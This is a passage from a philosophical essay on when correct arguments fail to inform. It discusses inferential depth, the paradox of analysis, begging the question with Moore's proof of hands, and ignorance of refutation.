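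The same thing can happen with philosophical beliefs. Someone may accept all three premises about free will for years, on different occasions, and still be surprised by what follows from them. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) applies the idea to degrees of belief. Suppose two events cannot both happen. The probability that either will happen should be the sum of their separate probabilities, but a reasoner with limited depth may give it a different value. As the limit on depth rises, the reasoner's beliefs approach ordinary probabilities.

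Depth is a less reliable guide to how hard an inference feels. D'Agostino and Floridi give a derivation with seven premises:

- not-U or S
- U
- if S, then R or not-U
- not both Q and R
- if P then Q
- if not-P then T
- if T and R, then V

The conclusion is V. We have U, so S, so R; then Q is false, so P is false, so T is true, and so V. In full, this takes eleven steps. But it needs no suppositions, so its depth is 0 and it is uninformative according to the theory. Most readers will probably find it harder than the argument about the alarm, which has a depth of 2. D'Agostino reports, from more than fifteen years of teaching first-year students, that nearly everyone learns to make depth-0 inferences correctly. That may well be true of single steps, but the teaching experience is weaker evidence about long chains of them.

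D'Agostino and Floridi cannot easily avoid this result, because their theory assigns depth 0 to any chain of depth-0 inferences, however long. Panahy (2023), in *Semantic Information and the Complexity of Deduction*, describes and criticises a rival theory by Francesco Berto and Mark Jago. They call an inference trivial if someone who accepted the premises and rejected the conclusion would be only a few steps from an open contradiction. A person who accepts "p" and "if p then q" but rejects "q" is one step away. Since the steps add up, a long chain of trivial inferences can be informative. This theory fits the seven-premise example better, but it requires a decision about how many steps count as "a few".

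*Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) measures depth differently, by counting the layers of inference between a conclusion and the premises already available. By that count, V is ten layers away from the seven premises, but only seven layers away if the reader has already been told R. Adding premises can never increase the number. Unlike the count of suppositions, this measure reflects, in this example, that a reader who knows more may have less left to work out.

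### Difficult is not the same as significant

Depth is still not a good test of whether an argument is trivial in the sense that matters to a reader of philosophy. The argument about free will has the same form, and so the same depth, as this argument about how Anna paid for her ticket: Anna came by train or by bus. If she came by train, she paid in cash. If she came by bus, she paid in cash. So she paid in cash. But only the argument about free will bears on whether anybody is ever responsible for anything.

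Panahy similarly objects that Berto and Jago's definitions depend only on an argument's logical complexity and ignore the richness of what its sentences are about. This objection concerns how informative a deduction is. The problem is worse for importance, because any score that depends only on logical form must give the argument about Anna's ticket and the one about free will the same mark.

Greater depth does not make an argument better, because difficulty of inference is neither necessary nor sufficient for significance. Someone working out a seating plan for a difficult wedding may have to suppose that an uncle sits at the first table, then that his former wife sits at the second, and so on through several layers before finding that only one plan is possible. The result may interest no one outside the family. The argument with which Edmund Gettier overturned a standard definition of knowledge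 in 1963 has a depth of 0 in outline: if the definition is right, the man in the example knows; he does not know; so the definition is wrong.

Oddly, the theory can even assign more depth to an uninformative statement than to a useful inference. "It will rain or it will not rain" has a depth of 1 when it is inferred from no premises, because with no information to start from we have to suppose that it will rain and then that it will not. The inference about the lost keys, which could help somebody find them, has a depth of 0.

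D'Agostino and Floridi have a good reply to all this. They were measuring something else, because they aimed to describe reasoners with limited time and memory. In *Analytic Inference and the Informational Meaning of the Logical Operators*, D'Agostino (2014) suggests that depth can measure the "cognitive effort" needed to recognise that an inference is valid. *Depth-Bounded Logic for Realistic Agents* (D'Agostino 2013) takes up the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's complaint that we cannot predict what people with given beliefs will do without a theory of which inferences they find difficult. A theory of limited reasoners should give the arguments about Anna's ticket and free will the same score, since someone who can follow one has the logical ability to follow the other.

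The reply succeeds, but it also shows that the theory covers little of the work of philosophy. Inferential depth measures the distance from given premises to a conclusion. In many philosophical arguments that distance is short, and the difficult part is finding the premises. Someone who already had Gettier's example and agreed that the man in it lacked knowledge would quickly see what followed.

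## How can a correct analysis of a concept be informative?

In many philosophical arguments, the hardest premise to find is a statement of what a concept such as knowledge, lying or causation consists in. Philosophers call such a statement a conceptual analysis, and their standard example is "to be a brother is to be a male sibling". The puzzle is how an analysis can be both correct and informative. If its two sides mean the same thing, it seems to tell us nothing, and if they mean different things, it seems to be wrong.

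The puzzle, known as the paradox of analysis, goes like this:

1. If an analysis is correct, its two sides have the same meaning.
2. If two expressions have the same meaning, we can replace one with the other without changing what a sentence says.
3. If we replace "male sibling" with "brother" in "to be a brother is to be a male sibling", we get "to be a brother is to be a brother".
4. So if the analysis is correct, it says only that to be a brother is to be a brother.
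5. Nobody can learn anything from that.
6. So if the analysis is correct, nobody can learn anything from it.

The same reasoning applies to any other concept, including those philosophers have argued about for centuries. If the reasoning is sound, every correct conceptual analysis is trivial.

### Moore's admission

The paradox of analysis got its name in 1942, in a volume of essays about the English philosopher G. E. Moore that opens with Moore's *Autobiography* (1942). In one of the essays, the American logician C. H. Langford wrote that if the expressions on the two sides of an analysis have the same meaning, the analysis "states a bare identity and is trivial", and if they do not, it is incorrect.

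This question was awkward for Moore, who relied on a distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing how to analyse it. He held that we all know for certain that the earth has existed for many years, but he was very doubtful about the correct analysis of that statement. It is hard to see what he could have doubted if a correct analysis only repeats what we already know.

In his reply to Langford, Moore set strict conditions for an analysis. Nobody can know or check that the concept being analyzed applies to something without also knowing or checking, respectively, that the concept offered as its analysis does. The expressions for the two concepts must also be synonymous. These conditions sharpen the paradox, because anyone who knows that Tom is a brother must already know that Tom is a male sibling.

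Moore was sure that "to be a brother is to be a male sibling" and "to be a brother is to be a brother" are different statements. He suggested that both must be partly about the words in them, as well as about the concept of a brother. But he could not see in what sense they were about the words, and admitted, "I cannot give any clear solution to the puzzle." O'Connor (1980) points out in *Moore and the Paradox of Analysis* that Moore did not develop the suggestion further.

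### Same thing, different sense

One answer is that "meaning" covers two things. The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, which is what it stands for, from its sense, which is roughly how it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but astronomers had to discover this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptions of Analysis in Analytic Philosophy* explains that an analysis might be correct because its two sides have the same reference, and informative because the second side has a different or more detailed sense.

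Two expressions can have the same reference without one being an analysis of the other. Langford's example is a cube. Most people can recognise a die or a sugar lump as a cube, but many would have to count its edges to find out how many it has. Every cube has twelve edges, so "cube" and "cube with twelve edges" apply to exactly the same objects, and it is hard to see how they could fail to. But people who count the edges already know what a cube is, or they would not know which object's edges to count. Langford was willing to call "a cube is a cube with twelve edges" an analysis in a loose sense, but Moore was not, because someone can know that an object is a cube without knowing that it has twelve edges.

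A defender of Frege's distinction could require the two senses to be more closely connected. But requiring them to be identical brings back the paradox, and a defender who requires less still has to explain what the connection is.

### Learning about words

Perhaps an analysis gives us information about language. Langford considered this answer with the example of the word "small". A grey elephant is a grey animal, but a small elephant is not a small animal. This is because "X is a small Y" means the same as "X is a Y and is smaller than most Ys". On this view, we learn from "to be a brother is to be a male sibling" that two different expressions have the same meaning, which we do not learn from "to be a brother is to be a brother".

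Moore thought that an analysis, in his sense of the word, was obviously not just a statement that two phrases have the same meaning. Suppose someone who knows no Finnish points to two phrases in a Finnish book, and a friend says that they have the same meaning. The person understands the friend but doesn't know what either phrase means, and so has learned nothing about the concept they express. We should learn something about knowledge from an analysis of it, and a philosopher writing in Finnish should be able to make the same discovery as one writing in English.

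### Concepts with parts

Another answer is that the two sides of an analysis differ in structure. "Male sibling" explicitly mentions two concepts, male and sibling, and shows how they combine, whereas "brother" mentions neither. Moore also required a difference of this kind for giving an analysis. He noticed, too, that it would be a mistake to translate the French word *frère* as "male sibling", but not as "brother". So even these two expressions seem to differ in meaning in some sense.

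If contents are this fine-grained, replacing "male sibling" with "brother" changes the sentence's content, and the paradox fails at its first or second step. But it is then harder to explain why the analysis is correct. If the two contents differ, a defender of the analysis has to show that it describes the original concept and not just a similar one with more parts. The defender might say that the concept of a brother already had those parts, but then the two sides seem to have the same content and differ only in wording.

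Structure also does not explain why we learn more from some analyses than from others. "Male sibling" has more structure than "brother", yet most English speakers would learn nothing new from analysing "brother" that way. An analysis of lying could have the same sort of structure and surprise nearly everyone.

### From following a rule to stating it

People can often follow a rule that they cannot state. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", but many would struggle to explain why. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his point, we can know how to ride a bicycle without knowing that we are following a particular rule.

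Langford applied a similar idea to concepts. He said that knowing what a sentence means is being able to use it when the occasion arises, so two sentences can have the same meaning without this being obvious. For example, if someone asked a woman with no brothers whether all her brothers are older than her, it would be odd for her to answer, "Yes, I have no brothers." This suggests that "all As are Bs" normally means that there are As and that none of them fails to be a B. People usually speak as though they know this, but few have put it into words.

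On one view, an analysis can teach people something by stating a rule they already follow. Similarly, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that a good analysis makes explicit a concept's role in a practice governed by rules, according to 3:16 AM's *Note On Philosophical Perspectives By Wilfred Sellars (6)*.

The main difficulty is identifying the rule. Langford imagined a child who has learned to pick out square objects but does not know what the number four is. Everything the child correctly calls square has four sides, and this fact helps cause the child's judgement, but the child may be unable to recognise it. A description can therefore fit someone's use of a concept perfectly without stating what the person has in mind.

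Many concepts may also have no exact analysis, if people classify things partly by their resemblance to typical examples. The forum post *Concepts Don't Work That Way* argues that the brain does not store concepts as sets of necessary and sufficient conditions, so philosophers who look for such conditions are looking for something that isn't there. But this does not solve the paradox, which is about what follows if an analysis is correct. And even if the post is right about the brain, a rule might still describe how people use a word, just as a rule of grammar can be accurate even if no speaker's brain stores it in that form.

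The most promising of these answers seems to be that an analysis takes people from using a concept to stating its rule. This explains why analysing "brother" as "male sibling" teaches most English speakers nothing, since they could already have said it. It also explains how they could learn from an analysis of a concept they have used correctly all their lives.

### What if a correct analysis really is trivial?

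We could also accept the paradox's conclusion and deny that it matters. On this view, a successful analysis is trivial, because it gives no new information to people who already fully understand the concept. But the analysis can be hard to find, and looking for it can improve our understanding.

Suppose someone is trying to work out what lying is. They first think it is saying something false, but a tourist who gives wrong directions by mistake has not lied. They then think it is saying something one believes to be false, but an actor playing Hamlet does this without lying. So they add that a liar is trying to make the audience think the liar believes the statement.

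By the end, this person knows which features of a lie matter and why two tempting definitions fail, so they can judge new cases and spot bad arguments that rely on either definition. Someone who only memorises the final definition learns much less. Few people could have explained why that definition was better than the alternatives, even though it may look like something everyone knew.

Oliva Córdoba (2021), in *A "want of clearness" in § 13 of Moore's Principia Ethica*, accepts that "a vixen is a female fox" expresses the same concept twice, but argues that it informs people through how somebody uses it. He compares it to Pontius Pilate's answer in the Bible when the chief priests asked him to change the notice on Jesus's cross. Pilate said, "What I have written, I have written." This was a tautology, but the priests learned from it that he would not change the notice. Similarly, someone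 can use the sentence about vixens to draw attention to the parts of a concept.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because "a vixen is a vixen" would not serve the same purpose. Something about the sentence that states the analysis must make it suitable for that purpose. Oliva Córdoba seems to allow for this when he says that the longer expression presents the parts of the concept better.

The more serious objection is that the view seems to contradict itself. If people understand lying better after they find the analysis, then they have learned something, so the analysis was not trivial for them. A defender can reply that they learned a different fact, namely that this analysis is correct and its rivals are not. That fact is not trivial, even if it is trivial that lying is lying, however we phrase it.

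This reply seems right. Most of an analysis's value may lie in the cases and arguments that support it, so its final sentence is a poor guide to what the work contributes. As with deductions, though, difficulty alone does not make an analysis valuable.

### Replacing the concept

Rudolf Carnap, a logical empiricist, made the more radical proposal that the two sides need not mean the same. His method, which he called explication, replaces a vague concept from everyday life or early science with a more exact one. The paradox does not arise, because nobody claims that the two concepts have the same meaning.

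One of Carnap's main examples was the replacement of warmth with temperature. On a cold morning, a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The new concept conflicts with some everyday judgements. Physicists count the change as an improvement because temperature, unlike the feeling of warmth, appears in many precise laws.

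In 1950 Carnap gave four criteria for a good explication. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most of its uses, have exact rules, be fruitful, and be as simple as the other three criteria allow. By "fruitful" Carnap meant that the concept helps us formulate many general laws or theorems. Some similarity can be sacrificed to meet the other criteria better. For instance, zoologists gained a more fruitful concept of fish by excluding whales, although many people had called them fish.

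There are good reasons to relax the demand for sameness of meaning. *Analysis, Schmanalysis* (Petersen 2008) traces much of the current suspicion of conceptual analysis to W. V. Quine's worry that the notions of meaning and synonymy are unclear. Moore himself admitted that he did not clearly know what he meant by calling the concepts of a brother and a male sibling identical.

Ordinary concepts can also be too vague to have only one correct analysis. Langford imagined a person who can easily sort triangles into isosceles and non-isosceles but is baffled by a triangle with three equal sides. The person's idea of isosceles fits "at least two equal sides" and "exactly two equal sides" equally well. Langford thought that once we have set out the different things someone might mean, it often stops mattering which one they did mean.

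The best-known objection is that explication changes the subject. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that if a philosophical problem comes from our ordinary concepts, we cannot solve it by replacing them with scientific ones. For example, a new, exact concept of blame will not tell someone whether they are to blame for breaking a promise unless it keeps whatever made them worry about blame in the first place. Carnap's similarity requirement offers some protection against this, but he deliberately left it loose.

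Beaney, in *Sinn, Bedeutung and the Paradox of Analysis*, takes a position between the two. He thinks analysis should extend or refine our ordinary concepts for particular purposes, not replace them, and that our ordinary understanding limits how far it can go. On his view, an analysis is good if, as part of a wider theory, it convinces us that our ordinary way of talking was imprecise and needed refining. This seems to describe many successful analyses well, but it makes their value depend on the purpose and on the rest of the theory, so a reader cannot judge it by comparing the two sides of a definition.

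### Obvious once someone has said it

A correct analysis of a concept states what readers already understood in practice, so it should seem obvious once they have read it, whether it is significant or trivial. Readers often call an analysis trivial because it seems obvious in hindsight, but that is only weak evidence of triviality.

If an analysis seems obvious once you have read it, that could be only weak evidence that it is trivial. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95% of trivial analyses and 90% of significant ones seem obvious to people who have just read them. If a reader first thinks an analysis is equally likely to be trivial or significant, and then finds it obvious, the probability that it is trivial should rise from 50% to only about 51%.

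The opposite mistake is to reject an analysis because it still seems open to doubt. Moore reasoned this way in his "open question" argument of 1903. He argued that "good" can't mean "what we desire to desire", because people can sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *George Edward Moore* objects that we can sensibly doubt many true definitions, especially those that rely on discoveries, as definitions in the natural sciences usually do. Someone who fully understands the word "water" can still wonder whether water is H₂O.

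A better test of significance is to compare what people who already use the concept well can say before and after they see the analysis. We could first ask them to define the concept, judge some difficult cases and give reasons for their judgements. They should write down their answers, because after seeing the analysis they could easily believe they had known it all along. Then we could show them the analysis with its supporting argument and ask them about new cases.

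Langford's definition of lying makes a good example. On his definition, people lie if they assert something in order to make a hearer think that they believe it, when in fact they do not. Suppose that before reading this, someone defines lying as saying something false. The two definitions give different answers in all these cases:

| Case | Saying something false | Langford's definition |
|---|---|---|
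| A tourist gives wrong directions by mistake | Lie | Not a lie |
| An actor on stage says "I am the Prince of Denmark" | Lie | Not a lie |
| A clerk who thinks the last bus has gone says it has not, to get rid of a customer, and happens to be right | Not a lie | Lie |
| A car dealer with no idea whether a car has ever crashed says that it has not, and happens to be right | Not a lie | Lie |

The first definition is clearly wrong about the tourist and the actor, but the other two cases are harder. Langford expected some people to object that a liar cannot be telling the truth, or that a liar must disbelieve what they say, not merely lack a belief about it. Even readers who reject his definition can now say exactly which part they disagree with, which is an improvement if they could not before.

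It would also help to give a second group of readers the same cases and the same amount of time, but no analysis. People often learn just by thinking about hard examples, so the comparison would show how much the analysis added. If both groups improved equally, thinking about the cases was enough to produce the improvement without the analysis.

The test would give "a brother is a male sibling" a score near zero, because most English speakers could have said so beforehand. It could give a high score to an analysis of lying even if every reader found the analysis obvious afterwards. But it does not measure whether an analysis is correct, which we would have to check separately, because a persuasive but false definition could also change what readers say. If the author offers an explication, a change in readers' answers is an improvement only if the new concept serves its purpose better than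 the old one.

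## When is a sound argument useless because it begs the question?

A sound argument begs the question when its audience could accept one of its premises only if they already accepted the conclusion. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this, and at least one has denied that it is a fault.

### Circular form is not the problem

In one sense, the premises of every valid argument already contain its conclusion, so this alone doesn't make an argument question-begging in a way that makes it useless. The argument about the lost keys is valid, for example, and it could help somebody find them.

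Under a stricter test, an argument begs the question when its conclusion is one of its premises. Ebert shows in *Question-Begging Arguments* that one purely formal definition makes every valid argument logically equivalent to a question-begging one. If some premises entail a conclusion, adding that conclusion as a premise does not change what they rule out. "The keys are in the kitchen or the bedroom, and not in the kitchen" rules out the same possibilities as "The keys are in the kitchen or the bedroom, and not in the kitchen, and they are in the bedroom". Only the longer version begs the question when used to argue that the keys are in the bedroom, so the fault can't lie in what the premises rule out.

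An argument can even repeat its premise as its conclusion and still be useful. Caravello, in *Breaking out of the Circle*, discusses Roy Sorensen's example, "Some arguments are in black ink, therefore some arguments are in black ink." Someone who doubted the conclusion could confirm it by seeing the argument printed in black ink. McKeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, points out that the reader's reason for believing the conclusion is then the sight of the argument, not its premise. So the example shows that we cannot pick out useless arguments by their form alone, but not that anyone can infer a statement from itself.

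### Robinson's challenge

Richard Robinson argued in 1971 that begging the question is not a fallacy. He thought you could properly condemn an argument only by saying that its conclusion does not follow or that you do not accept its premises. The charge of begging the question seems to do neither, so he considered it improper. He called the ban on begging the question a "rule of an old-fashioned competitive game", meaning a kind of debate that Aristotle described.

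Sorensen answered Robinson in 1996 with an argument whose premise and conclusion were both "There is a fallacy of begging the question." Robinson could not call this a good argument without accepting its conclusion. If he objected that it begged the question, he would be making a charge he had called improper. But Sorensen admitted that Robinson could simply say the premise was false.

Caravello tries to close this escape with another argument:

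1. We can properly condemn a deduction if and only if it is invalid or unsound.
2. We can properly condemn this deduction.
3. So this deduction is invalid or unsound.

Robinson is committed to line 1, and the argument looks valid. If line 2 is true, the argument is sound, yet its conclusion is that it is unsound. If line 2 is false, we cannot properly condemn the argument, so by line 1 it is sound and line 2 is true. Caravello concludes that there must be other grounds for condemning an argument. But line 2 refers to the argument it belongs to, much as "This sentence is false" refers to itself. Such sentences cause trouble for many otherwise unobjectionable theories, so Robinson could reasonably attribute the contradiction to the self-reference.

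A simpler reply is that someone who accepts an argument's conclusion can still criticise the argument. A historian cannot fault the premise or the reasoning of "Plato is dead, therefore Plato is dead", but can correctly say that the argument is useless to someone who doubts that Plato is dead. This criticism is neither of Robinson's two complaints.

Robinson is right that doubters can usually just say "I don't accept that premise," but the charge of begging the question is more informative. An author can often answer a doubter by giving evidence for the premise. If the premise begs the question, the author has to establish the conclusion first, which makes the argument unnecessary.

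### Reasons that do not depend on the conclusion

Most theories of begging the question are epistemic, meaning they concern knowledge and reasons for belief. In *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, Ritola (2009) divides them into objective theories, which are based on what anyone could know in the circumstances, and subjective theories, which are based on what particular people believe and why. Biro's theory is objective, while those of David Sanford and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong are subjective. Frank Jackson instead asked how a doubter would assess the evidence.

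| Philosopher | An argument begs the question if... |
|---|---|
| Biro | nobody in the circumstances could know, or reasonably believe, one of its premises independently of the conclusion |
| Sanford | the person making the inference believes a premise, or believes that the premises imply the conclusion, because they already believe the conclusion |
| Sinnott-Armstrong | a person's belief in a premise depends on their belief in the conclusion, or on their reason for believing the conclusion |
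| Jackson | anyone sane who doubted the conclusion would have background beliefs that made the evidence for the premises no evidence at all |

One of Sanford's examples shows how these conditions can conflict. Someone argues that all the members of a club attended the University of Texas and Twardowski is a member, so Twardowski attended the University of Texas. The club admits only people who went there, but the arguer doesn't know about this rule. He believes the general premise because he has asked every member, including Twardowski.

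Sanford thinks the argument begs the question because the arguer relied on the fact about Twardowski to reach the general premise. Biro and Siegel disagree, because anyone could learn the general premise from the club's rule. They allow that the arguer may beg the question even though the argument does not. McKeon suggests that the answer depends on the argument's purpose. The argument succeeds if it is meant to state good reasons available to anyone, but fails if it is meant to report the arguer's own reasons. This seems right, and it means two critics can give opposite verdicts without either being mistaken.

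Objective theories do better with arguments whose conclusions nobody believes yet. Ritola imagines people who know that they live either in a world with a trustworthy God, where clear perceptions are reliable, or in a world run by a demon, where they are not. Two of them consider the argument "I clearly perceive that there is a God; therefore there is a God". Neither believes the conclusion, so neither can have based the premise on it. They can still see that they would have no right to trust the perception unless they first knew which world they were in. Ritola concludes that we need both kinds of theory.

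Jackson also described many apparently circular arguments as "misleading advertising". Suppose a philosopher has just seen a colleague, Jones, in the back room. Someone asks where Jones is, and the philosopher says, "He's either in the library or in the back room. I've just come from the library, and he wasn't there. So he must be in the back room." All of this is true. But the listener will assume the philosopher had some separate reason for thinking Jones was in one of those two places, such as knowing his habits. If the listener then hears that Jones often works in the café, they may doubt the conclusion, though this should not matter because the philosopher saw Jones in the back room.

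Readers of philosophy can usually best judge whether an argument begs the question by asking what reasons its audience has to accept or reject the premises. For example, someone might argue that all lying is wrong, that telling a friend you like an ugly haircut is lying, and that telling the friend this is therefore wrong. A reader who believes on religious grounds that all lying is wrong, but has never thought about compliments, learns something from this argument. Another reader rejects the first premise because they think kind lies are harmless. The argument begs the question against this reader unless the author can support that premise without assuming that kind lies are wrong.

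### What an opponent has granted

Dialectical theories judge whether an argument begs the question by the rules of the discussion and what each side has agreed to. Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, gives an example in which Bob and Helen argue about tipping. Helen says that tipping is a bad practice because people who receive tips feel undignified. When Bob asks why they feel undignified, Helen replies that it is because tipping is a bad practice.

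Two rules would prevent this exchange. When someone asks why a statement is true, the answer may use only premises the questioner is already committed to. And people may ask why a statement is true only if they are not already committed to it. Helen's first answer works only if Bob has granted that people who receive tips feel undignified, in which case he may not ask her to defend that claim. If he has not granted it, she needs a premise he accepts, and she cannot use the claim that tipping is bad because he disputes it.

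Walton thinks the purpose of an argument is to remove someone's doubt about its conclusion by using premises that this person accepts or can come to accept. An argument begs the question if it fails in this purpose because it is circular. Some circular arguments do not fail. Suppose Bob accepts that tipping is bad because of what Helen says about dignity. Later he withdraws his agreement about dignity but still accepts that tipping is bad. Walton thinks Helen may now use the claim that tipping is bad to persuade him about dignity.

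But why does Bob still think tipping is bad? If the claim about dignity was his only reason, he should now doubt both claims, and Helen's argument gives him no reason to believe either. If he has found another reason, his beliefs are no longer circular. The rules cover only what Bob has said, which could be the same in both cases, so it seems we also have to ask about his reasons.

People can also refuse to grant a premise that they have good reason to accept. If refusing a premise always made an argument useless, a stubborn reader could defeat any argument. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) discusses an example from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Someone rejects the premise that Smith is in either the library or the dining hall because they want to believe that he is not in the dining hall. They have forgotten that Smith said yesterday that he would spend the day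 moving between the two. An argument that uses the premise may beg the question against this person and still be reasonable for them to accept.

The great advantage of the dialectical approach is that we can check people's commitments in what they have said or written, whereas their beliefs are private. Walton recommends developing both approaches together. A critic of a published argument could first check which premises its opponents have granted in print, and then ask what reasons they have to accept the others.

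### Moore's hands

In 1939 G. E. Moore offered a proof that there is a material world, from the premise that here is a hand. Philosophers have since discussed a version that aims at a more specific doubt:

1. I have hands.
2. If I have hands, I am not a handless brain in a vat.
3. So I am not a handless brain in a vat.

A brain in a vat is a brain that someone keeps alive in a tank and feeds hallucinations, in this case of a hand. The argument is valid, and line 2 could hardly be false. If the person giving the argument has hands, it is sound. Yet it seems useless, because a handless brain in a vat would have the same experience and could reason the same way with the same confidence. Marc Alspector-Kelly compares arguments like this to trying to find out whether an informant is sincere by asking her, since she will say yes either way.

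Many philosophers explain the problem as a failure of transmission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) says that a person's justification for a premise, based on some evidence, transmits to a conclusion if and only if three conditions hold:

- The evidence justifies the person in believing the premise.
- The person knows that the conclusion follows from the premise.
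- At least part of the person's justification for the conclusion comes from these two facts.

An argument transmits no justification to its conclusion if a person is justified in believing the conclusion only for other reasons. The philosopher Crispin Wright gives the example of Jessica and Jocelyn, whom you know to be indistinguishable twins. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica and reason that she is Jessica, so she is not Jocelyn. But her looks can justify you in believing that she is Jessica only if you already have some other reason to think that she is not Jocelyn, so the argument gives you no new reason to think so. If you had seen Jessica's name in her passport instead, the same argument could have given you a new reason to believe that she was not Jocelyn.

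Wright thinks that Moore's proof fails in the same way. An experience of hands justifies someone in believing that they have hands only if they already have justification for accepting that they are not hallucinating. Wright is not a sceptic, because he thinks we are entitled to accept such things without evidence and so can be justified in believing that we have hands. But he thinks we cannot acquire that entitlement by arguing from the premise that we have hands.

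Roger White supports this verdict on the brain-in-a-vat version with probability theory. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a patient wakes up after an accident. Before looking, she thinks there is an 89% chance that she has her hands, a 10% chance that she has lost them, and a 1% chance that she is a handless brain in a vat about to hallucinate hands. She then seems to see her hands, which rules out the ordinary case in which she has lost them:

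| Possibility | Before looking | After seeming to see hands |
|---|---|---|
| She has hands | 89% | 98.9% |
| She has lost her hands | 10% | 0% |
| She is a handless brain in a vat | 1% | 1.1% |

A person's experience of hands is good evidence that she has them. But it also slightly raises the probability that she is a brain in a vat, since that hypothesis predicted the experience. So evidence for the premise of a valid argument can be evidence against its conclusion. White's reasoning applies less directly to Moore's original proof, because the absence of a material world alone would not lead anyone to expect an experience of hands.

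James Pryor defends the proof. He thinks an experience of hands immediately justifies us in believing we have hands, without any prior reason to reject the idea that we are brains in vats. We lose that justification only if we get evidence for such an idea. On this view, the proof transmits justification to its conclusion, but it fails to persuade a sceptic because anyone who already doubts the conclusion ought to distrust the experience that supports the premise. Hazlett (2006), in *Epistemic conceptions of begging the question*, similarly accepts that a person's reasoning can be permissible even if they could not present it as an argument without begging the question.

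Annalisa Coliva takes a position between Wright and Pryor. She thinks that we have to assume that we are not brains in vats before experience can justify our beliefs, but that we neither have nor need justification for the assumption. The three views differ as follows:

| Philosopher | What must we have before an experience of hands can justify "I have hands"? | Does the proof transmit justification to its conclusion? |
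|---|---|---|
| Wright | Independent justification for accepting that we are not brains in vats | No |
| Coliva | The assumption, without justification, that we are not brains in vats | No |
| Pryor | No independent justification for denying that we are brains in vats | Yes |

Duncan Pritchard offers a different defence. He thinks that someone who really sees that she has hands has a better reason to believe it than someone who is hallucinating, because nobody can see that they have hands unless they do. If conditions are good and she has no particular reason to suspect a hallucination, he thinks she can come to know that she is not a brain in a vat. Wright objects that she cannot tell by reflection alone whether she is seeing or hallucinating.

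White's calculation seems a serious problem for Pryor's defence of the brain-in-a-vat version, although several philosophers have replied to it. But Pryor is surely right to distinguish whether an argument can justify someone in believing its conclusion from whether it can persuade someone who doubts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that these differ, since an argument's power to remove doubt varies with its audience.

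### Arguments that convert nobody

In *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects*, Davies distinguishes deciding what to believe from settling a question. People who are deciding what to believe can start from what they already accept and work out what follows. People who are trying to settle a question for someone who doubts the answer need premises that do not depend on that answer. An argument can be useful for one project and useless for the other.

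Even circular reasoning can help people organise their beliefs. In one of Walton's examples, residents tell the city that their bus service is poor because few people use it, and that few people use it because it is poor. This argument would not convince anyone who doubted that the service was poor, but it partly explains why the service stays poor, since low demand gives the city no incentive to improve it. Someone might have known for years that the service was poor and that few people used it without seeing that each problem helps sustain the other.

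In *Petitio Principii*, Cummings defends another argument of this kind: my grounds for a thesis are inadequate, so my claim to know it is deficient. Cummings argues that the premise and conclusion imply each other. But someone who had never considered the two together could admit that their evidence was weak and still claim to know the thesis. The argument would show them that they cannot maintain both the admission and the claim, even if the thesis is true.

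A passage quoted in *Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998) points out that people also use arguments to refute claims. Every valid argument shows that nobody can consistently accept its premises and reject its conclusion. This can be important even if it changes nobody's mind about the conclusion, because it shows that anyone who still rejects it must give up at least one premise.

Moore's argument is a good example. Suppose a woman says that she has no justification for believing that she is not a handless brain in a vat. She must then either admit that she has no justification for believing that she has hands, or deny that having justification for a belief always gives her justification for whatever she knows follows from it. Most people would find both options unattractive. The argument will not remove her doubt, but it shows her that the doubt has worse consequences than she may have thought.

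Not every ineffective argument has this value. Someone who rejects the argument about Plato gives up only the conclusion they already doubted. An atheist who hears the argument from 2+2=4 to God's existence has to reject its "if" statement, but had no reason to want that statement to be true. An argument shows that rejecting its conclusion has a real drawback only if the doubter must give up something they believed, or would have liked to believe, for other reasons.

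### Finding the premise that does the work

A reader who suspects that an argument begs the question can check it in four steps:

1. Name the people whom the argument is supposed to persuade, and find out what they already accept.
2. Imagine that they still reject the conclusion after reading the argument. Find the premise they would reject along with it, since this is probably the one doing the work.
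3. Ask what reason they have for that premise. Leave out the conclusion, and anything they could believe only because they believed the conclusion.
4. If no reason remains, ask what rejecting the premise would cost them.

For example, an author argues that nobody is responsible for an action that was settled before they were born. If determinism is true, everything a person does was settled before they were born. So if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything.

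An argument that determinism rules out responsibility is naturally aimed at compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible for their actions even if determinism is true. They will probably accept its claims about determinism, so the author mainly needs to defend the premise that nobody is responsible for an action that was settled before they were born. If the author supports this premise only by saying that determinism would remove responsibility, the argument begs the question against them.

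But suppose the author describes a scientist who designs an embryo's brain so that the resulting man will steal a particular car at thirty. Many people would say the man is not responsible for the theft, and they can make this judgement without first deciding whether determinism removes responsibility in general. The example therefore gives them some independent support for the premise. A compatibilist may still reject it, but should then either say that the man is responsible or explain how he differs from an ordinary thief whose actions were also settled before birth.

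## When does a correct argument answer the wrong question?

A correct argument can fail to advance a dispute because its conclusion does not answer the question people were asking. This fault is called ignoratio elenchi, Latin for "ignorance of refutation", a name that comes from an ancient theory of debate.

### Refuting the claim itself

In the debates that interested Greek logicians, one person defended a claim while another asked questions, trying to make the defender admit its opposite. Aristotle, in *On Sophistical Refutations*, set out what the questioner must do to succeed. The conclusion must follow necessarily from what the defender has granted, without assuming the point in dispute. It must also contradict the defender's actual claim, not just one that sounds like it, in the same respect and at the same time. To adapt one of his examples, if the defender has said that one carpet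 is twice as long as another, a proof that it is not twice as wide does not refute the claim.

Aristotle thought every fallacy breaks some part of this definition. In an invalid argument, the conclusion does not follow. An argument that begs the question assumes the point in dispute, and one that plays on an ambiguous word may contradict the defender's words but not what the defender meant. Yet Aristotle also listed ignorance of refutation as just one of thirteen fallacies. People commit it when they forget a condition such as "in the same respect".

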